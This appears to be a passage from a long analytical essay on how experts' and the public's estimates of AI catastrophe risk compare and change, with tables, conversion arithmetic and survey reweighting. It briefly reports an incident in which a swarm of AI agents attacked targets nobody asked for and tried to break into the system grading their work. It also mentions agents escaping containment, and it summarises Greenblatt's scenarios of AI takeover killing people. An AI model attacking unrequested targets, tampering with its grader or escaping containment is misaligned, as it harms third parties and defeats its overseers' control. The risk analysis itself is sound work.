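Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, so some people saw Hubinger's post as deliberate fear marketing, and others saw it as a disastrous mistake by a company that needed investors. Critics who call such warnings marketing argue that describing a product as dangerously powerful makes it sound valuable, and that frightened politicians will pass rules that large, established companies can meet but smaller rivals can't. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. She cites a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

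Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if warnings of doom raise the value of every leading AI company. But his post accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to raise its value.

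His answer doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. Axios defended them on other grounds, reporting that its journalists had spoken to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked and concerned". Outsiders cannot check those conversations, and Axios also called the public warnings vague and impossible to validate.

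The dates are better evidence, because they show that neither Hubinger nor Amodei invented his pessimism for investors in 2026. Hubinger gave his 80% years before the share sale, on a forum whose readers were mostly already interested in AI risk, and Amodei gave his 10–20% in July 2023. Commercial motives are still possible, because Anthropic was also raising money in 2023 and had taken in $450 million two months before Amodei's remark. A company can also profit from a belief that its staff sincerely hold, for instance by choosing when to publicise it. Such a motive would help explain when a figure appeared, but wouldn't show whether the figure was too high.

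### The case for slowing down

By 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons:

1. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
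2. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He did not give a new probability of catastrophe based on either reason. The botnet forecast covers when a disaster might become possible but not how likely it is, and hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is far less severe than extinction.

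The essay does show that Amodei changed his mind about policy. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI companies needed to slow down, and he repeated this on 13 September in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei (2026) had warned against "doomerism" in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The two positions are compatible, since someone who thinks disaster is avoidable has more reason to try to avoid it.

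His support for slowing down doesn't necessarily mean that his estimate had risen above 25%. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. However, his worry about self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack does suggest that he thought the danger had grown.

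Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Its first step was for companies to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be policing itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Ronacher objected that METR had strong ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

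At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also explains that he dislikes treating the danger as a "fixed, random probability of disaster" because its size depends on what developers and governments do. He argues that they can make it "very small" with the right choices. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

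This view of the risk is compatible with his 25%, because a single estimate can average over the choices people might make. Suppose there is an even chance that companies and governments choose well, which leaves a 5% risk, or badly, which leaves a 45% risk:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%.

If the autumn's promises raised the chance of good choices from 50% to 70%, the overall estimate would fall to 17%. If faster progress also raised the risk after bad choices from 45% to 70%, the estimate would return to about 25%. Some of Amodei's published reasons would raise his own estimate and others would lower it, so readers cannot tell from them whether it went up or down.

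## Making figures from different years comparable

Lists of estimates usually give one number per person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, introduces its list with a discussion of extinction, then gives 46% for Christiano and 10–20% for Hinton. But Christiano's 46% includes permanent dystopias that need not kill anyone. His figure for the death of most humans was 20%, so he and Hinton roughly agree on that outcome. The review does note that definitions of doom vary, and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* also advises caution in direct comparisons. Arithmetic can correct for some differences in time horizon, outcome and respondents, but each correction needs an assumption that may be wrong.

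### From a decade to a century

The usual way to change an estimate's horizon is to assume that the risk is the same every year. To survive a century, humanity then has to survive ten equally dangerous decades in a row, so a 10% risk per decade becomes

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% per century.

In the other direction, a 10% risk per century becomes

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1% per decade.

Hubinger's 2026 estimate of more than 10% within ten years implies an average annual risk at least ten times that of Ord's 2020 estimate of 10% within 100 years.

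A constant rate makes much less sense for AI than for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so the risk should be low until such systems arrive and high while people are first trying to control them. It should then fall, either because people have learned how to control AI or because they have lost control. TechSpot (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself.

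Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of arriving in the following 90, with a 20% risk of catastrophe in either case. The forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk is then 12% over ten years and 16% over 100 years. Converting the ten-year figure to a 100-year figure by assuming a constant rate would give 72%.

The 2022 forecasting tournament offers a real test, because the same people gave estimates for three dates. The medians that Hadshar reports for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity imply these yearly risks:

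| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise steeply after 2030 and fall somewhat after 2050. Extending the 2030 estimates to 2100 at a constant yearly rate gives about 3% for the experts, who actually estimated 12%, and 0.1% for the superforecasters, who estimated 2.13%. Extending the 2050 estimates comes much closer, giving 13% for the experts and 2.0% for the superforecasters. The conversion is therefore least accurate when one horizon ends before the forecasters expect dangerous AI and the other ends after it.

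The assumption of a constant rate can also fail over very long periods. Assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' median for extinction rose only from 6% by 2100 to 7% by 2200, while a constant rate would have raised it to about 13%. The experts apparently expected humanity to be fairly safe if it got through the first decades. Superforecasters did not share this view. Their figure rose from 1% to 3%, slightly more than a constant rate implies.

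Converting estimates to the same date can make them appear to agree when their assumptions differ. At a constant rate, Ord's 10% by 2120 becomes 5% by 2070, the same as Carlsmith's 2021 figure. But Carlsmith gave dangerous systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070 and implied a risk of about 8% if they did, whereas Ord's figures imply a 50% chance of AGI within the century and a 20% risk if it arrives. If Ord had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 35%, the same 20% risk would have made his estimate for that date 7%, and Carlsmith would still have considered the technology more likely to arrive by then and less dangerous if it did.

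Some estimates can be compared without assuming anything about timing, because a person's estimate for a longer period can't be lower than their estimate for a shorter period within it. Hubinger's estimate for the next century must therefore also be above 10%. That is higher than Ord's central figure, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### From takeover to extinction

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He expects about half of the people now alive to die on average. The 25% comes from three causes:

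- Industrial expansion (15%). AI systems that build factories and power plants as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. Keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to spare humans could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a wish is about 85% likely, but sees perhaps a 20% chance that it wouldn't suffice, for example because rival AI systems were racing one another.
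- The takeover itself (5%, if industrial expansion does not kill everyone). Killing large numbers of people might make it easier to seize power or to keep it.
- A desire to kill people or change them beyond recognition (4%). Training might leave an AI system with strange preferences about humans in particular.

Together these give

15% + 4% + (85% × 5%) ≈ 23%,

which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%.

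Shlegeris, who says he mostly agrees with Greenblatt's notes, puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at 35%. If a takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction, the chance of extinction is about 9%, close to Hubinger's "over 10%". Much of the apparent disagreement between Shlegeris and Hubinger arises because one figure is for takeover and the other is for extinction.

The match is inexact because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. Extinction in 2300 after an AI takeover in 2035 would count towards the 9%, but Hubinger's estimate covers only deaths by 2036. If half of the extinctions happened by 2036, Shlegeris's comparable figure would be between 4% and 5%. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if AI systems rewire their brains against their will until they are effectively different people. Hubinger's figure may include extinction without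 a takeover, for instance if people used AI to make a virus.

The 25% is one person's guess, from notes that Greenblatt calls "pretty low-effort". One reader gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about humans even slightly, reasoning that developers who could instil such care would probably also have prevented the takeover. On that view, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction, and Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would become about a 30% chance of extinction. Another critic's figures imply that 78% of takeovers would end in extinction, if that includes cases where AI keeps a handful of people in zoo-like conditions.

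Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should change what people do, because a takeover would leave humans powerless and probably ruin most of the future even if they survived. But the disagreement matters a lot when comparing estimates. Hinton, for example, has given 10–20% for both takeover and extinction. If a takeover had a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a 10–20% chance of takeover would mean only a 2.5–5% chance of extinction.

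The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk can also depend on the deadline, as it did in the forecasting tournament. Dividing the experts' median for extinction by their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives about 6% for 2030, 22% for 2050 and 25% for 2100. The superforecasters' ratios for the same years are 1%, 4% and 18%. Dividing medians is crude, but applying the 2100 ratio to an estimate of catastrophe by 2030 would clearly overstate the risk of extinction by then.

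### Changing the mix of respondents

If a survey reports the mean answer for each group of respondents, readers can calculate what the overall mean would have been with a different mix. Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on AI risk allows this. Among those who named an employer, the five from MIRI averaged 80% and the other 22 averaged 27.8%, so their joint mean was

(5 × 80% + 22 × 27.8%) ÷ 27 ≈ 37%.

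In the other survey published that June, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, or about 2%. With that share, Bensinger's mean would have been

(2% × 80%) + (98% × 27.8%) ≈ 29%.

The other survey's mean was 23%, so MIRI's larger share accounts for more than half of the gap. The rest must come from wording, answer format, other differences between the two samples, or chance. Chance alone might explain it, because if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 6 points, as large as the remaining gap.

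This calculation leaves out the 17 respondents who did not name an employer, whose mean was about 45%. If none of them worked at MIRI, reweighting the whole sample lowers its mean only from 40% to about 36%, and the larger share of MIRI staff explains much less. MIRI staff could account for this group's high answers only if five or six of its members worked there. That would mean 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI researchers who received the survey replied, a rate of 59–65%, compared with 38% for everyone invited. More likely, some pessimists at other organisations left the employer question blank.

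Reweighting makes a bigger difference to the longest comparison available. Müller and Bostrom found a mean of 18% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in 2012 and 2013, and Grace and colleagues found 9% in 2023 with a question of the same form. But most of the earlier respondents were conference-goers, who were more worried than the others. The Greek researchers and most-cited authors, who were more like Grace's respondents, averaged only about 7%. Among similar kinds of researcher, the mean was therefore about 7% in 2012–13, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Even this is not a reliable trend, because the 7% comes from just 55 answers and Grace's respondents had to imagine more capable machines.

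Reweighting can correct only for traits that a survey recorded and that are related to people's answers. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience how much they already knew about the arguments for AI risk. Before the event, people who knew little and people who knew a lot gave similar estimates, so reweighting by knowledge would hardly narrow the gap with AI researchers. The decision to attend a talk about human extinction probably mattered most, and reweighting can't correct for that because everyone in the audience had made it.

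Differences in wording are even harder to correct for. The surveys that Grace led in 2022 and 2023 included both the question about long-run effects and the direct one about extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean answer to the long-run question fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, while the mean answer to the direct question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Multiplying the direct answer by 0.9 to estimate the long-run one would have been about right in 2022 but far too high in 2023.

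The same numbers provide one of the best comparisons of estimates from before and after the release of ChatGPT. On the direct question, the mean rose by half a percentage point, well within the range of chance, and the median stayed at 5%. On the version about "human inability to control" advanced AI, the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4% and the median stayed at 10%. Each 2022 figure comes from only about 150 people, so this comparison could miss a change of a few points, but not a doubling.

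### The main figures side by side

Copying estimates from one list to another can introduce errors. Hadshar gives James Fodor's 2020 estimate as 0.0005%, a hundredth of the 0.05% in Aird's spreadsheet. Someone probably mistook the decimal 0.0005, which equals 0.05%, for a percentage.

The table also includes an early range from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, as quoted by a commenter in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. For Amodei's 2023 estimate, the table uses the wording in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025): a chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

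Two figures are directly comparable here if they answer the same question and come from either the same people or samples chosen in much the same way. Each such pair shares a row marked "Yes". Figures in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Date | Who answered | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Directly comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's 170 experts | 18% (mean) | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None | AI can do most human professions | One figure |
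| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–10% | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | None | One figure |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 5%, 5%, 5% (medians) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | None | AI outperforms workers at every task | Yes, similar samples |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 1–10% | "Severe, even existential catastrophe" | 100 years | None | One figure |
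| 2020 | Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | None, but allows for a serious response | One figure |
| 2020 | Shah | 5%, then 9% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | None | None | Yes, same person |
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | 10% (median) | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | None | One figure |
| 2021, 2022 | Carlsmith | 5%, then over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | None | Yes, same person |
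| May 2021 | Bensinger's 44 respondents | 30% (median) | Future "drastically" worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | None | None | One figure |
| 2022, 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 15.7%, 16.2% (means) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None | Yes, similar samples |
| 2022, 2026 | Tournament's AI experts, then a broader expert panel | 12%, 5% (medians) | More than 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | None | No, different kinds of expert |
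| March 2023, by 2026 | Alexander | 33%, then 20% | AI catastrophe, then AI eliminating humanity | None | Second figure assumes AI that humans cannot stop | Only roughly |
| April–May 2023 | 11 concerned forecasters | 25%, then 20% (medians) | Extinction or very long-lasting collapse | To 2100 | None | Yes, same people |
| April–May 2023 | 11 sceptical forecasters | 0.10%, then 0.12% (medians) | Extinction or very long-lasting collapse | To 2100 | None | Yes, same people |
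| April 2023 | Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | None | None | One figure |
| July 2023 | Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | None | One figure |
| 2023, 2025 | Amodei | 10–25%, then 25% | Civilisation-scale catastrophe, then things going "really, really badly" | None | None | No, wording changed |
| 2024, 2026 | Hinton | 10–20% both times | Extinction | 30 years | None in most reports | Yes, same person |
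| Before 2026, January 2026 | Dalrymple | 40–50%, then 5–8% | Extinction | None stated | Second figure assumes no further progress on alignment | Only roughly |
| February 2026 | 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | To 2100 | None | One figure |
| March 2026 | Kestin and Soares's audience of 89 | About 50%, then 70% (medians) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | AI companies largely unimpeded | Yes, same people |
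| 2026 | Shlegeris | 35% | AI takeover | 10 years | None | One figure |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | One figure |

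## Whether revisions followed evidence, attention or a change of respondents

Few published estimates are true revisions, and a published figure can change for at least three reasons. The forecaster may have learned something about AI, heavy news coverage may have made the danger feel closer, or an average may have moved because different people answered.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
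|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The same people change their figures in both directions after surprising results, and name the result | Surprises pass without revisions, or revisions go only one way |
| Attention | Figures rise around news peaks, with no new argument behind them | A news peak passes and repeated measurements stay flat |
| Change of respondents | Group averages move while individuals do not | The average moves as much among people who answered both times |

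The evidence test counts only surprising results. Muehlhauser already expected computers to beat humans at Go, so he had little reason to revise after AlphaGo. The tests can't always separate evidence from attention, because one event can supply both. ChatGPT taught researchers something about language models and put AI on front pages in the same month. People may also settle on a respectable reason after changing their minds, so a stated reason is helpful but not conclusive.

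### How the earlier cases sort

| Case | Change | Stated reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 40–50% to 5–8% | Behaviour of language models | Evidence |
| Hubinger, one route to catastrophe | 5–10% to 1–5% | Behaviour of language models | Evidence |
| Alexander | 33% to 20% | Friendly models encouraged him, but he does not explain the fall | Partly evidence |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | 25% to 20% (medians) | Mostly the public and political response | Evidence about society |
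| Writer of *My AI vibes are shifting* | 5% to 1% | AGI further off, and social and economic changes | Evidence, loosely |
| Shah | 5% to 9% | Thought more about sudden jumps in ability | None |
| Carlsmith | 5% to over 10% | Two of his own beliefs conflicted | None |
| Hendrycks | About 20% to over 80% | None quoted | Cannot be sorted |
| Experts in 2022 and 2026 | 12% to 5% (medians) | Different kinds of expert | Respondents, at least partly |

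The revisions by Dalrymple and Hubinger most clearly followed evidence, and both lowered their figures. None of the named people who raised a figure gave a surprising AI result as the main reason. The explanation that revisions followed evidence therefore fits these decreases but not the increases.

This may partly reflect who happened to publish a number early. Language models surprised Hinton and alarmed Bengio, but neither had an earlier estimate to raise. In 2026 Bengio said that his work on Scientist AI had made him more hopeful and that agents escaping containment had made him more pessimistic. Someone who follows the evidence should respond this way, but he gave no figures for either change.

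News coverage explains when people publish estimates better than it explains when they change them. Christiano, Bengio and Amodei all gave well-known figures in the year after ChatGPT's release, and Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" on the night of Coxon's resignation, but none of these was clearly a revision. Shah, Carlsmith and Dalrymple changed their estimates outside both news peaks. The concerned forecasters lowered theirs during the 2023 peak, because some of them took the attention as a sign that society might deal with the danger. Among the AI researchers in Grace's surveys, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment hardly changed from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement both came between the two surveys. If publicity strongly affected researchers, their answers should have changed more over that period.

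A change of respondents is the best explanation for some of the largest movements in group averages. Experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell by more than half between 2022 and 2026, but many of their estimates for other risks also fell, which suggests that the later panel was less pessimistic in general. The apparent halving between Müller and Bostrom's survey and Grace's also disappears when similar kinds of researcher are compared. Neither comparison fully establishes the explanation, because that would require knowing that individuals' views had stayed the same, and no study followed the same experts throughout.

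In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) suggest why new results might change so few people's minds. They used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, and two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Opponents disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, for example, expects countermeasures to keep up with AI attacks, much as spam filters keep up with spam, while Roman Yampolskiy argues that a failure to control superintelligence would leave no second chance. Each can accept a new benchmark score without giving up his belief. Guests' arguments on a podcast may differ from the reasoning that first convinced them, but the result fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where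 weeks of discussion barely changed the sceptics' views.

### Why a forecaster should not expect to revise in a known direction

As the waterfall example showed, a forecaster can sometimes predict which way her estimate will probably move, but the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal her current one. If her estimate is 10% but that average is 15%, she should move to 15% now instead of waiting for the evidence.

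Carlsmith infers from this rule that forecasters should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. If the forecaster at 10% saw a 60% chance of her estimate reaching 20%, her average future estimate would be at least 12%, even if it fell to zero in every other case.

The limit gives a rough measure of how surprising each rise should have been to the person who made it. Shah's move from 5% to 9% had at most a 56% chance of happening, Carlsmith's own doubling at most 50%, and Hendrycks's fourfold rise at most 25%. The same limit applies to falls if we use the chance that things go well. Dalrymple's estimate of that chance rose from about 55% to about 93.5%, a change that was at most 59% likely. A big fall from a middling estimate therefore needs less explaining than a big rise from a low one.

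One large rise is poor evidence that someone had underreacted before. If 100 people start at 5%, 25 of them can reach 20% without anyone having made a mistake, provided that the other 75 fall to zero. The 25 also have more reason to write about their change. Repeated rises by one person would be stronger evidence. Someone who was making no mistake would have at most a one in eight chance of going from 5% to 10%, then to 20% and then to 40%. None of the people whose figures appear here has published such a series on a single question.

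Carlsmith thinks people who consider doom unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, since most of the evidence they see should support what they already believe. For instance, they might expect AI progress to stall, or researchers to learn to read what goes on inside a model. He therefore treats steadily growing worry in such a person as a warning sign. The waterfall example is an exception, because the passenger learns that the danger is ahead before learning how big it is.

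Carlsmith grew more worried after he published his 5% estimate in 2021. He writes that the figure plausibly implied he would grow less worried as the evidence came in, and he wishes he had asked himself whether he expected that. So at least one forecaster underreacted, by his own account. He thinks people should give up old figures rather than keep them for consistency, and that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should "just say 'oops.'"

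The same reasoning applies to expert alarm. Suppose a sceptic refuses to go above 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for AI risk, but would then go above 1%. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper, the estimate should already be above 0.1%, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. Warnings from famous scientists are evidence too, but people who could foresee them should have allowed for them in advance. Carlsmith also applies the rule to pessimists, so that anyone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

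### What a talk did to its audience

Kestin and Soares directly measured the effect of hearing the argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One objection was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

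Attendees filled in the same anonymous form before and after, and picked one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already known:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
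|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers may have revised theirs more because they had not heard the arguments before, or because they were more open to pressure from a confident speaker and a sympathetic room. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. This could mean that they learned a lot from an hour's conversation, or that it made a difficult question feel simpler than it is. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support any conclusion.

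The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. Attendees rated their earlier knowledge only on the second form, when those shaken by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they did. Everyone heard the same speaker on the same evening, so the 89 answers are not independent tests of the argument. Attendees could also guess which way the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would try to change their estimates. A rational listener allows for that in advance and raises their estimate only if the case is stronger than expected.

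The choice to attend probably affected the audience's mean estimate more than the talk did. The mean started 34 points above the AI researchers' 2023 mean, and the talk added six points. Kestin and Soares report a similar spread in agreement with the 2023 extinction statement. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and 93% of the audience before Soares spoke.

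An experiment on AI experts found a much smaller effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, and concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

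Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety or take jobs in it, and the survey included safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded it. The readings had only a weak effect, so there is little evidence that a brief introduction would close the gap.

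### One question to the public, 2023 to 2026

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023) and again three years after the first poll (YouGov, 2026). Two of the readings in between come from YouGov's report on its 2025 polls, and the lowest reading comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing website that reported YouGov's results.

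| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Three weeks after GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | 43% | Six months after the extinction statement |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Over two months after OpenAI previewed o1 |
| March 2025 | 37% | Soon after the first agents for paying customers |
| June 2025 | 43% | Just before AI's gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad |
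| March–April 2026 | 45% | Five months before Coxon's resignation |

Public concern was about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, despite three years of rapid AI progress. In between, it fell by ten points and then recovered. The later polls each had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 36% to 45% is probably real, but the difference between the first two readings could be mostly chance.

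Neither evidence nor attention explains the whole series well. Reasoning models were a large advance, but measured concern was lowest shortly after the first of them appeared. Fading interest in ChatGPT could explain the decline, but concern did not rise between the first two polls, even though the extinction statement made headlines around the world in that period. Concern recovered in 2025 as people began to use agents, though the polls don't show that agents caused the recovery.

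Concern also differs from probability, since a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction or resigned to a 30% chance. In another April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did, so some of the answers probably reflect a general unease about the future. The surrounding questions changed too. The extinction question was the last of three in the first poll, but in the published 2026 results it comes after a long series about deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs, which could make people more anxious before they answer it.

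Concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives, a difference the national figures don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Both groups had lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may have followed different news or trusted different messengers. Each poll also used a new sample, and people can change what they call themselves, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who identified as liberal.

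That September, Axios wrote that AI risk had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. On the 30th, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This figure can't be compared directly with the 45% from April, because a different pollster asked a different question, and a "potential threat to human survival" is easier to worry about than the end of the human race. Only a new poll with the April wording could measure how much the September coverage changed opinion.

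### Two people who showed their working

The blogger whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year published enough detail for readers to separate his reasons. He had used a list of eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "superalignment is a tractable problem", at least one of which a person has to accept in order to reject doom. He gave each claim a probability and combined them, which came to 37.5% in 2025. He then multiplied the result by three discounts:

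- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters were not very worried.
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials did not seem worried either.

Together the discounts left 9% of the original figure, or 3.38%. He admitted at the time that he had put the risk at 1–5% before he began the calculation, and that a result in that range might reflect confirmation bias. One reader pointed out that the discounts largely determined the result.

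A year later he went through the claims again. New evidence raised some of his answers and lowered others, increasing the combined figure by less than five points. Dropping two of the discounts and reducing the weight of the third had a much larger effect.

Most of the rise in his estimate therefore fits none of the three explanations. Like Carlsmith, he decided that his earlier reasoning had been wrong. Attention may have contributed, since he noted that developers and officials were no longer silent. But he also concluded that their silence should never have reassured him, and he could have worked that out in 2025. By Carlsmith's limit, a rise this large should have had at most a 19% chance of happening.

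The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a fuller account of how attention affected his own thinking in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Until 2026 he had worried more about climate change and had avoided thinking hard about AI. He explains that he feared what he might have to do if the danger turned out to be real. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without trying to reduce it. He compares this avoidance to refusing to read a book on animal rights for fear of having to give up meat.

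That changed when Gowers's colleague Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after receiving his own Fields Medal in summer 2026, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he should be and had decided it was time to find out. He later learned the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day.

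Much of what Gowers encountered was new to him but not to specialists. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. In it he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now calls such objections "layer-1 arguments", meaning those that come to mind first and that specialists answered long ago. He came to the subject because of the attention it was getting, but he then had to judge the specialists' answers on their merits, and he writes that he is still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

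Gowers's case also shows that publication dates can mislead. He started writing his post before AI risk "suddenly became a hot topic", and the new interest led him to throw away his draft and begin again. He published the post on 16 October, five weeks after Coxon's resignation, so anyone matching statements to news peaks would count it as a result of the uproar.
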